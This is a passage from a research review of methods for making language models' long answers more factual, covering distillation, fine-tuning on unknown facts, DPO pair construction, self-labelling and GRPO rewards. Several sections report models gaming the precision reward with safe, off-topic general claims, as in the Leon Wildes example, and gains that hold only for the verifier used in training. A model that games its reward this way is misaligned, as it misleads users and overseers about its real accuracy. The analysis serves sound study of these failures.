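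Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with 360 million to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 23,900 short questions from six datasets. Their main result uses *pass@16*, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct. They report that fs1 raised pass@16 for Qwen2.5-32B by 6 to 14 percentage points, but elsewhere in the paper they give the gain on ComplexWebQuestions as 16 points.

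The results are much weaker when the model gives a single answer, which is what a user normally gets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the six Qwen2.5 models, averaged here over the six question sets with equal weight.

| Parameters | Original model | Original, told to think step by step | Fine-tuned on plain traces | Fine-tuned on fs1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 10.8 | 14.8 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
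| 1.5 billion | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.0 |
| 3 billion | 28.2 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 28.1 |
| 7 billion | 35.9 | 36.3 | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| 14 billion | 39.0 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 40.2 |
| 32 billion | 41.8 | 42.4 | 41.9 | 42.0 |

The smallest model gained 6 points, but none of the others gained more than about 1. For models with 1.5 billion parameters or more, prompting the model to think step by step, with no training, worked better than fs1. At several sizes, traces with knowledge-graph hints were also less useful than plain ones. ComplexWebQuestions, which supplied the training questions, was the only benchmark on which models of every size improved, by 1 to 7 points. On SimpleQA, the 32-billion-parameter model's score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

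If a model's answers become more varied, pass@16 can rise while single-answer accuracy stays flat, because sixteen different guesses are more likely to include a correct one than sixteen similar guesses. Zhang and colleagues also sampled the fine-tuned models with a setting that allows more unlikely words than the one they used for the original models, which may explain part of the difference. They describe pass@16 as an upper bound, since reaching it would require a way to pick out the correct answer. The fs1 experiment therefore provides little evidence about long answers, where no such step is applied to each claim and a model that varies its guesses more could write more false statements.

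### Training on facts the model does not know

Zhang and colleagues checked that the teacher's final answer was correct, but not whether the student already knew the facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed why this can matter. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short questions about facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

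They first sorted the questions by how reliably the model answered them, asking each one 170 times using ten prompts with different worked examples. They labelled a fact *HighlyKnown* if the model's most likely answer was correct with every prompt, *MaybeKnown* if it was correct with only some prompts, *WeaklyKnown* if the correct answer appeared only when they sampled less likely responses, and *Unknown* if it never appeared. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of these facts and tested it on other questions.

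The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. When training stopped at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned them all. By then, the accuracy of a model trained only on Unknown facts had dropped from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on HighlyKnown questions, which it had answered reliably before training.

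Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in a linear equation fitted to results from throughout training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same share for unknown facts. Learning an unknown fact thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning a known one raised it. The equation accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

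The model did better after training on MaybeKnown facts (43.6%) than on HighlyKnown ones (40.5%), because it also had to learn to answer when it was less certain. Replacing the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" removed the damage from long training. The model then declined about 41% of test questions and answered 61.8% of the rest correctly. Overall, it answered 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered.

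*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. In the smaller Qwen model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess in general. In support, they found that training on Unknown facts also lowered accuracy, though by less, on kinds of questions absent from the training set. Kaplan and colleagues tested another explanation, that similar facts interfere with each other. They taught a model which countries invented places belong to, naming the places with either name-like words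 such as "Bergadena" or random codes. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like words but by at most 4 points with the codes.

A general habit of guessing should have appeared in both cases, since the model learned the same number of false facts each time. Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of memory. In it, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the stored answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the internal representations of the two names are. As this model predicts, the damage decreased with each step that made the invented names less like names. The test doesn't fully rule out guessing, because a model might learn to guess only about strings that look like codes.

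They also reduced the damage from 15 points to 2 by penalising the model whenever its predictions moved away from those of an earlier copy of itself. They call this self-distillation, although it involves no stronger model. When they fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions with paragraph-style answers, the penalty reduced the loss on known facts from 7.4 points to 1.7. They measured that loss with short questions, too.

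### The model's own text in long answers

Two experiments tested how the source of the training text affects the accuracy of long answers, without using reasoning traces. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2 7B on biographies of 500 people. One version was trained on biographies the model had written from memory, and the other on biographies it had written using retrieved documents. The biographies written using documents were more accurate, with 55.4% of their facts supported compared with 39.1%, but the version trained on them was less accurate, at 35.7% compared with 37.9%.

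The gap is small. Training on the model's own unselected text didn't help either, since the model started at 39.1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the retrieved documents introduced facts that were new to the model.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) separates the effect of the training text's source from the effect of filtering it. The study trained three 7-billion-parameter models on biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. The text came either from Wikipedia or from the model itself, and in some versions a filter removed doubtful claims from the model's text. One filter compared each claim with Wikipedia, and another used a probe of the model's internal state to predict whether the claim was true. The probe was trained on labels derived from Wikipedia articles about other subjects. The study limited every version to the same number of claims per training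 text. The table shows the results for biographies by Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Training text | Supported claims (%) | All claims per answer | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 78.1 | 0.0 |
| Wikipedia | 32.9 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Model's own, claims kept at random | 42.2 | 15.5 | 5.6 |
| Model's own, claims that Wikipedia supports | 60.5 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| Model's own, claims that the probe rates as true | 65.9 | 12.7 | 11.9 |

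The model trained on its own text, with claims kept at random, wrote answers as long as those of the model trained on Wikipedia. It was 9 points more precise, even though its training text contained many more errors. Across the nine combinations of model and subject, this training did better than training on Wikipedia in six and worse in three. With the Wikipedia filter added, it did better in all nine. Familiar text thus helps most reliably when the false claims are also removed, as in Chen and colleagues' recipe.

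The random version is also a reason for caution about Chen and colleagues' result, because precision rose by more than 10 points without any selection for truth, as answers shrank from 78 claims to 15.5. The best version improved precision much further, but multiplying precision by the number of claims suggests that its biographies contained only about 8 supported claims, down from about 25.

### Why the two kinds of fine-tuning can have opposite effects

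A stronger model's traces are bound to include facts that the student has never learned. The student gives the names and dates in those facts a low probability, so fine-tuning adjusts it most strongly to predict them. It can then learn these facts at the expense of similar ones, or learn to state details confidently when it doesn't know them. The teacher's traces may also encourage this false confidence. When DeepSeek-R1 writes that it recalls a fact, it may well have stored that fact, but a smaller student can learn to write the same sentence without having stored the fact.

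Text sampled from the student is safer because the student already assigns it a high probability. Choosing the most precise of ten samples favours responses that include details the student gets right and omit those it gets wrong. Chen and colleagues' short training run should also help, since Gekhman and colleagues found that unknown facts did little harm until several passes through the data.

Parts of this account have direct support. Training on unknown facts can damage a model's recall in short answers, and training on a model's own filtered text led to more precise long answers than training on Wikipedia text did. Applying these findings to reasoning traces is an inference, because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their starting model on a stronger model's traces for the same 3,000 questions, and Yao and colleagues did not measure whether unfamiliar facts caused the losses in distilled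 models. The fs1 results also show that distillation need not do much harm, since students trained on a few thousand correct teacher traces mostly kept their average accuracy on short questions.

Selecting from a model's own samples doesn't remove every unfamiliar fact either. If the model guesses a date in all ten responses and one guess happens to be right, that response gets a higher score and is more likely to become the training target. The model then learns to state a date it does not reliably know. Such a fact would count as WeaklyKnown in Gekhman and colleagues' scheme. When they trained a model only on WeaklyKnown facts, its accuracy fell from 39.2% at the best stopping point to 35.4% at the end of training.

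## What does preference optimisation on reasoning traces add?

Preference optimisation adds the bad examples that supervised fine-tuning lacks. When Chen and colleagues applied it after fine-tuning, average precision rose from 55.9% to 67.8%. The answers also regained the detail they had lost, but the win rate fell from 51.0% to 37.8%.

### The DPO loss

Chen and colleagues used DPO, which minimises the following loss for each pair:

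L = −log σ( β · log[p(c | x) / p₀(c | x)] − β · log[p(r | x) / p₀(r | x)] )

Here x is the question, c is the chosen response and r is the rejected one. The model being trained assigns a response probability p, and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it was before this stage, assigns it probability p₀. The first logarithm is positive if training has made the chosen response more likely, and the second is positive if training has made the rejected response more likely. The function σ turns the difference between them into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the chosen response is better.

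The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference copy. With a larger β, smaller changes in probability are enough to lower the loss, so the model stays closer to the reference copy.

The two copies are identical at the start of training, so both logarithms are zero, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one. The difference between the logarithms, multiplied by β, is then 0.14, σ is 0.53 and the loss is 0.63. The loss also falls if both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

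Precision determines only which response counts as chosen and does not appear in the formula, so a 12-point gap has the same weight as a 60-point gap.

### How Chen and colleagues built the pairs

The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 4,000 questions reserved for this stage, using the same two example traces as before, and scored them with VeriScore. From the 45 possible pairs for each question, they considered only those in which precision differed by more than 10 percentage points and the chosen response was within 10% of the rejected one in length. They kept the pair with the largest difference in precision and dropped the question if no pair met both conditions, which left 3,700 pairs.

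Suppose three of the ten responses to a question look like this:

| Response | Length in words | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| B | 420 | 28 of 40 | 70% |
| C | 210 | 18 of 20 | 90% |

Choosing C over A would give the largest difference in precision, 40 points, but C is 47.5% shorter than A, so the length rule excludes the pair. B is 20 points more precise than A and only 5% longer, so B over A meets the rule and becomes the training pair.

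Training on this pair makes all of B more likely, including its 12 unsupported claims, and all of A less likely, including its 20 supported ones. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this problem by labelling every sentence. The model then learns only from the correct sentences in the chosen response and the incorrect ones in the rejected response.

### Why unmatched pairs shorten answers

Removing false statements makes a response more precise but also shorter, so without the length rule most chosen responses would be the shorter ones. Training could then reduce the loss on most pairs at once by teaching the model to end its answers sooner, whereas teaching it that a particular date is wrong helps with only one question. Chen and colleagues introduced the rule because DPO had made the model's answers much shorter in this way.

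Small differences in length between chosen and rejected responses can affect how many claims a trained model makes. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) reports one series of runs with Llama-3 8B in which the chosen responses had an average length of 466, while the average for the rejected ones rose from 449 to 461 and then 468. The number of claims in the trained models' answers to LongFact questions fell from 151 to 140 and then 128. A 4% increase in the length of the rejected responses thus went with a drop of about 15% in the number of claims. In the same test with Phi-3, a smaller Microsoft model, the number of claims hardly changed.

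The 10% tolerance could therefore still push the model somewhat towards shorter answers, if the chosen response was usually the shorter one. But Chen and colleagues' DPO stage made answers longer than fine-tuning alone had, so shortening them was evidently not its main effect.

### Higher precision, lower win rate

In the table, the arrows for precision and win rate run from the fine-tuned model to the model with DPO added. The figures for supported claims begin with the starting model.

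| Question set | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 75.1 → 79.7 | 36.8 → 26.2 → 32.4 | 55.7 → 47.2 |
| FAVA | 62.1 → 70.5 | 30.7 → 18.5 → 26.6 | 49.0 → 33.7 |
| AlpacaFact | 70.1 → 79.2 | 30.7 → 22.9 → 33.9 | 43.1 → 32.5 |
| Biography | 36.5 → 46.6 | 10.3 → 8.9 → 12.1 | 56.5 → 48.3 |
| FACTORY, hard questions | 26.6 → 50.9 | 7.8 → 7.1 → 16.4 | 54.9 → 30.1 |
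| FactBench, hard questions | 65.1 → 79.7 | 28.3 → 21.3 → 33.0 | 47.0 → 35.0 |

Fine-tuning and DPO together raised average precision by 22.8 points, each contributing about half. DPO also raised the average detail level from 17.5 to 25.7 supported claims, slightly above the starting model's. Dividing supported claims by precision gives a total of about 37 claims per answer, compared with 30 after fine-tuning and 51 at the start. DPO thus added about eight supported claims per answer and removed one or two unsupported ones, whereas fine-tuning had raised precision mainly by making the model include fewer claims.

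The win rate fell on every set. Matching lengths can't prevent this, because two responses of equal length can differ in how well they address the question. For example, when asked about a little-known bridge, one response might give details such as the designer, span and opening date, but get half of them wrong. Another of the same length might mostly explain how suspension bridges work and get nearly everything right. The pair passes the length rule, and training favours the general explanation even though it barely answers the question.

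The FACTORY results fit this account. Even leading models reached only about 40% precision on these questions when the set appeared, yet an 8-billion-parameter model without a search engine more than doubled its supported claims, while its win rate on them fell by almost 25 points. The model may have learned to fill its answers with safer, less specific facts.

The 11.9-point gain over fine-tuning is also small enough that it could come largely from irrelevant claims, judging by Amatya and colleagues' filtering test on other models. But high precision doesn't require less helpful answers. Chen and colleagues' later online version, whose reward included a judge's comparison with the starting model's answer, reached almost the same precision with a win rate of 54.4%.

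Part of the lower win rate may come from style. In an earlier DPO experiment, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023) noticed that the trained models wrote plainer sentences and sometimes gave facts out of chronological order. GPT-4 rated one model's answers as less conversational than before in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. A judge that favours a conversational tone would score such answers lower even if they stayed on the subject.

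### How much the traces contribute

DPO did not work well as the only training stage. Without prior fine-tuning, the model often failed to write a trace followed by an answer in the required format, even after Chen and colleagues added pairs that favoured correct formatting. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the format directly, while DPO only changes how likely one response is relative to another.

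It is harder to tell whether DPO improved the reasoning itself. The loss covers both the trace and the answer, but the label depends on factual precision, so a badly reasoned trace is labelled as chosen if an accurate answer follows it. Chen and colleagues also don't report results for a model trained on the same questions without traces, so their results don't separate the value of the trace from the value of preference training.

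*Reasoning Matters* (2026) suggests that DPO may act mostly on the answer. In reasoning models that answer questions about images, it found that the preference for the chosen response grew faster in the answer than in the trace. A version trained only on preferences between answers mentioned objects missing from the image about as often as one trained on preferences between whole responses. Long factual answers may behave differently, since the model has to recall facts in the trace instead of describing a picture.

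Preference pairs can also be based on the quality of the trace itself. *VeriCoT* (2025) tests reasoning steps with a logic checker and pairs a trace that passes with one for the same problem that fails. DPO on these pairs raised the pass rate by 4.3 percentage points and the rate of correct answers with verified traces by 3.4 points. The tasks were reasoning problems with definite answers. The logic checker tests whether steps follow from their premises, so it would not catch a wrong date that the model recalled at the start.

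### Earlier work without long traces

Tian and colleagues were among the first to use DPO for factual accuracy in long answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 and Llama-2 models on short biographies and answers about medical conditions. For each question, they sampled six or ten answers and used every pair with unequal scores, regardless of length.

The answers were ranked in two separate ways, by FActScore with Wikipedia as its evidence and by the model's own confidence. For the confidence ranking, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers in the largest matching group.

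| Llama-2 7B | Biographies: correct / incorrect facts | Precision (%) | Medical answers: correct / incorrect facts | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1 | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6 | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4 |

Ranking with Wikipedia increased the number of correct facts in both subjects, so preference training doesn't always shorten answers, even without a length rule. Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement for Llama-1. They measured its precision on biographies at 58.2% before DPO and 84.6% after, a gain of 26 points, compared with 25 on FActScore. For medical answers, they found a smaller gain than FActScore did, 18 points rather than 27.

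Confidence worked less well. Its weakness as a label is that it measures how consistently the model answers the question, whether or not that answer agrees with the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist and the model answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim scores 95%.

FLAME, by Lin and colleagues, extended this approach to general instructions. Its pilot study showed that the source of the chosen responses matters as much in DPO as in fine-tuning. DPO on Llama-2 7B's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, raised the model's precision from 39.1% to 41.6%. When the chosen biographies came from the same model with retrieved documents and the rejected ones from the model without them, precision fell to 23.5% and errors rose from 22 to 35 per biography. As in fine-tuning, the documents probably introduced facts that the model had not learned.

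The full FLAME method used Llama-2 70B and two scores. A model with access to retrieved documents scored each response's factual precision, and the fine-tuned model itself scored how well the response followed the instruction. Lin and colleagues added preference pairs based on factual precision to the ordinary pairs for helpfulness. They used the factual pairs only for instructions that called for facts, and discarded a pair if its two responses differed by more than 0.5 on the instruction-following score. FLAME scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than a model with standard training, and won 51.2% of comparisons with it.

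Amatya and colleagues reproduced only half of this result. Their version of FLAME scored 54.2 on FActScore, above the published 47.9, but its win rate was only 37.7%. They had to substitute open reward models for unreleased ones and use a different judge, so this doesn't prove that the published win rate was wrong. It does suggest that how well FLAME preserves helpfulness depends heavily on the model that scores it. In their wider comparison of factuality methods, preference optimisation and the other alignment stages barely changed the model after supervised fine-tuning, so Chen and colleagues' 12-point gain from DPO is unusually large.

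### When the model labels its own pairs

Search and human labels are expensive, so other researchers have used the model's own judgement to rank responses. None of these experiments involved long reasoning traces.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) showed the model each claim with a question about it, and asked whether the claim was a true or false answer. They scored each response by averaging the probability the model gave to "true" across all claims. Unlike Tian and colleagues' confidence score, this score comes from the model judging the claim itself. Because the models were overconfident, the team first trained them to tell right answers from wrong ones, using about 82,000 prompts from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tests. The best version therefore relied on known answers, though not on labels for the biographies.

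Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO), by Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, builds preference pairs using agreement between samples. It generates 30 responses to a question and groups sentences with similar meanings. A sentence adds one point to its response's score if its group contains at least two sentences, and subtracts one if it stands alone. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Building a pair took 3.3 seconds after sampling, compared with over 15 minutes when GPT-4 checked the facts.

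The table shows the results for biographies. The counts for ACPO are rough estimates, made by multiplying the average number of claims by precision.

| Method | Model | Precision (%) | Supported facts | Unsupported facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Alignment | Llama-1 7B | 30.7 → 38.3 | 7.7 → 8.5 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
| Self-Alignment | Llama-2 7B | 40.5 → 46.5 | 8.8 → 12.1 | 12.7 → 14.4 |
| ACPO | Llama-3 8B | 55.9 → 58.0 | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 |
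| ACPO | Phi-3 | 41.7 → 51.8 | 37 → 35 | 51 → 32 |

Precision improved every time, but two of the four models also wrote more unsupported facts because their biographies became longer. Without the extra training in judging answers, Self-Alignment raised precision by only 0.6 and 2.2 points. ACPO raised precision on LongFact questions from 79.8% to 82.1% for Llama-3 and from 78.0% to 84.6% for Phi-3. ACPO also outperformed FactAlign, which uses labels from outside evidence, in three of four comparisons.

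Shorter biographies don't explain Phi-3's gain. When the researchers always chose the shortest response, Phi-3's biographies shrank from 88 claims to 11, but precision rose by only about one point. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* found a 10-point gain from randomly shortening training texts, so the effect of brevity seems to depend on the model and the training method.

Self-labelling works because many invented details change from one sample to the next. It fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a model lists the philosopher Quine as a Bellevue psychiatrist in 12 of 30 answers, and names a real Bellevue psychiatrist in only one. ACPO adds a point for the sentence about Quine, because a sentence needs only one match among the other samples, and subtracts a point for the correct sentence, which has none. DPO then makes the error more likely and the correct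 statement less likely. Asking the model whether Quine worked there doesn't help if it has stored the false association, since it will probably answer "true". *Stick to What You Know* (2026) points out that a model's stored knowledge can include false beliefs, so text that matches its knowledge can still be wrong.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that self-judgement was weakest on questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured how often a model rated a correct answer as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Llama-2 7B scored 80% on common-sense questions but 51% on TruthfulQA, which tests for these misconceptions. The extra training raised the TruthfulQA score only to 59%.

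A second round of ACPO also showed that agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Phi-3's average agreement score rose from 1.27 to 2.30, but its precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. Tracking the agreement score alone would have missed this drop, which the researchers attribute to overfitting after long training.

### Newer ways to label pairs

Some methods add outside information to correct such errors. *FAITH* (2026) estimates a model's knowledge from the consistency of its answers, then uses a second model with access to Wikipedia to correct the first model's responses. It trains with online reinforcement learning on short questions, and the results don't carry over well to long answers. When Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it without the correcting model, its answers to long-form questions shrank to one word. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference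 Learning* (2026) keeps DPO and uses true-or-false labels to correct pairs in which the preferred response is less factual.

Outside labels bring a different risk, that some of the measured improvement is specific to the verifier that supplied them. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) measured this in clinical texts based on supplied patient evidence. According to the verifier used to select the preference pairs, DPO reduced the share of unsupported claims from 10.7% to 1.9%. According to GPT-4o, which judged the same texts, the share fell only from 11.6% to 6.4%, so much of the apparent improvement was specific to the verifier. Chen and colleagues' DPO result could be inflated in the same way, though the clinical figures can't show by how much.

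The clinical method also controls how much of the evidence the paired texts cover, and it did not show the loss of helpfulness that Chen and colleagues found. Two researchers compared 50 pairs without knowing which model wrote each text. They preferred the trained model's text in 51 of 100 judgments and the original model's in 19.

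## Do answers become more accurate, or only shorter, longer or less relevant?

Online reinforcement learning, the last method Chen and colleagues tried, made answers more accurate without making them much shorter. Precision rose by 23 points and the number of supported claims increased. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the new answers beat the starting model's slightly more often than they lost. Some of the gain may still come from stating safer, more general facts, because versions trained without a relevance reward also became more precise but had lower win rates.

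The two earlier methods couldn't distinguish gains in accuracy from changes in length or relevance. Fine-tuning raised precision mainly by cutting claims, and DPO raised it further, but its win rate was much lower. Online training makes these effects easier to separate because accuracy, detail and relevance each have their own term in the reward. The researchers could change one term, retrain the model and compare the results.

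### How the online training works

For an answer with T claims, F of them supported, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second rewards detail, and its logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the one before. The third rewards relevance. To judge it, the starting model writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the answer being scored and picks the better one. The constants λ and μ weight detail and relevance. A response that lacks the required trace-and-answer format gets −1 instead.

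Chen and colleagues' main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1. An answer with 28 of 40 claims supported then gets 28/41, or 0.68, plus 0.1 if the judge prefers it. The judge's preference therefore adds as much as a 10-point gain in precision.

The update method is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes four responses to a question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own. Suppose the rewards are 0.78, 0.68, 0.59 and 0.55. The average is 0.65, so the first response is 0.13 above it and the last 0.10 below. Training makes every token of the first response more likely and every token of the last less likely, in proportion to these differences. It also limits how much a single update can change a token's probability, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. As in DPO, the credit a trace receives depends on the answer that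 follows it.

GRPO improves on the earlier methods in two ways. A large gap in precision has more effect than a small one, which was not the case in DPO. Short responses also no longer benefit overall from scoring well by chance, as they can in fine-tuning. GRPO lowers the probability of short responses that scored badly by chance, so the two effects cancel out on average.

The method needs a score for every new response, about 16,000 of them for 4,000 questions. The original VeriScore took two minutes per response, so scoring them one after another would take about 22 days. Chen and colleagues rebuilt it to extract claims from all sentences at once, run the searches concurrently, and judge all the claims in parallel. Their version takes less than five seconds per response, which reduces the total to about 22 hours.

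### What each part of the reward changed

Chen and colleagues trained five versions with different rewards. The table shows averages over the six question sets. It includes measured counts of unsupported claims, so there is no need to roughly estimate the total number of claims here.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
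| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

After training, the main model makes about 40 claims per answer, down from 46, with 11 fewer unsupported claims and 5 or 6 more supported ones. The number of supported claims could not have risen if training had only taught the model to leave out doubtful claims.

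The version with all three terms and λ at 0.01 is the best evidence that shorter answers don't explain the gain in accuracy. It makes as many claims per answer as the starting model, 45.6, but nine more of them are supported. Its win rate against the starting model, with GPT-4o as judge, is 51.8%, so the two models' answers are about equally good by that measure.

When the weight on detail, λ, was raised to 0.1, answers grew to 61 claims, and the number of supported claims was 88% higher than at the start. Precision stayed at 67%, but the win rate fell below half. Chen and colleagues consider both the main model and the λ = 0.01 version reasonable choices, depending on whether a user prefers direct answers or fuller ones.

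### Why a precision reward did not shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues warn that a model can earn a precision reward by saying less, and report that they saw this in their experiments. But in the table, the version trained only for precision writes more supported claims than the starting model, and far more than the fine-tuned model's 17.5.

The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. An answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but earns only 1/2, or 0.50. Ten true claims earn 10/11, or 0.91, and thirty earn 0.97. The incentive to add claims soon fades, since going from thirty true claims to forty adds less than 0.01. The 1 could therefore have kept the answers from becoming very short, but it can hardly explain why they grew.

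Safer, more general facts are a better explanation for the growth, and they may also have lowered the win rate after DPO. Adding a claim raises an answer's precision when that claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. Adding general statements, which are more likely to be true, can therefore raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

An answer from an early experiment shows this strategy clearly. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details about his work were "not readily available", and offered to explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about the subject. The answer scored well on VeriScore for both detail and precision, although it contained almost nothing about Wildes.

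Adding the detail reward to the precision reward made the problem worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the win rate was 36.9%. The researchers read the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Comparing the versions shows roughly how much precision a model can gain by making irrelevant claims. Adding the relevance term to precision alone lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate by 10.9 points. Adding it to precision and detail lowered precision by 7.4 points and raised the win rate by 14.9. Even if all the lost precision had come from irrelevant claims, they would account for only a small part of the total gain in precision. The true share could be larger, because the relevance term may not remove every irrelevant claim.

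The weight on relevance is low enough that a mostly off-topic answer can still score higher than a relevant one. Suppose one answer makes one true claim about Wildes and 30 true claims about immigration law, for a precision term of 31/32, or 0.97. Another describes his life and gets 8 of 12 claims right, for 8/13, or 0.62. Even if the judge rejects the first answer and prefers the second, the second reaches only 0.72. The relevance term can change the ranking of two answers only if their precision terms differ by less than 0.1.

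Small differences between the versions may also be due to chance. With λ at 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds only about 0.007 to the reward, yet the version trained with the term that rewards supported claims wrote 8 more of them than the precision-only version. This small but consistent reward may have had a large effect, or two training runs may differ by that much anyway. The table has one result per reward and no error margins.

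### Results on the six question sets

The arrows run from the starting model to the main online model.

| Question set | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0 → 79.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 → 70.3 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3 |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2 → 79.7 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 → 47.1 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8 |
| FACTORY, hard questions | 22.2 → 54.8 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1 |
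| FactBench, hard questions | 53.3 → 77.1 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8 |

On LongFact and FAVA, precision rose by about 20 points while the number of supported claims hardly changed, so the improvement came almost entirely from fewer unsupported claims. Biographies improved on all three measures. They are also a fairly demanding test, because a question about one named person leaves less room for general facts, though the Wildes answer shows that it leaves some room.

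The FACTORY results are more doubtful than the others, as they were after DPO. The small Llama model reached 54.8% precision on questions where DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 22.3%, so it probably wrote safer claims here too. FACTORY is also the only set where GPT-4o judged the starting model's answers to be better. It accounts for about two-fifths of the average rise in supported claims. Without it, precision would still rise by 21 points on average, but answers would gain only 3 or 4 supported claims.

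### Answer length, detail level and trace length

"Longer" can mean that the answer has more words, that it has more detail, or that the trace is longer. An answer can get longer without becoming more detailed if the model adds false claims or padding, so Chen and colleagues don't use length to measure detail. The trace can also get longer or shorter while the answer stays the same.

Precision falls slightly as answers get longer. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for texts of 100 to 500 words, changing only the requested length in the prompt. In biographies of 183 people, precision was about 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In descriptions of other subjects, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

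Researchers tested three possible reasons why precision falls as answers get longer. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. When they put a wrong date of birth in the first sentence of a biography and let GPT-4o continue, precision fell by only half a point in the second sentence and was slightly higher over the whole remainder than without the change. The second was that a long preceding text makes accurate writing harder, but new passages were equally precise whatever came before them. The results supported the third reason, that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to use less certain ones. Precision dropped more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several.

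This helps explain the Wildes answer. After a model has generated all the reliable facts it can about a lawyer, it can still generate many about immigration law, so changing the subject keeps precision high as the answer gets longer.

When GPT-4o's biographies became five times longer, their precision fell by 4 points. At that rate, the drop from 46 to 40 claims in Chen and colleagues' experiment is far too small to explain a gain of 23 points. Precision may depend more on length for a small Llama model, which has learned fewer facts and probably runs out of reliable ones sooner. But the version that kept all 46 claims still gained 22 points, so shorter answers would not explain the gain even if precision fell much faster with length.

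During Chen and colleagues' online training, reasoning traces and answers both lengthened sharply at first and then levelled off. Because the two grew together, the experiment can't show whether longer traces made the answers more accurate.

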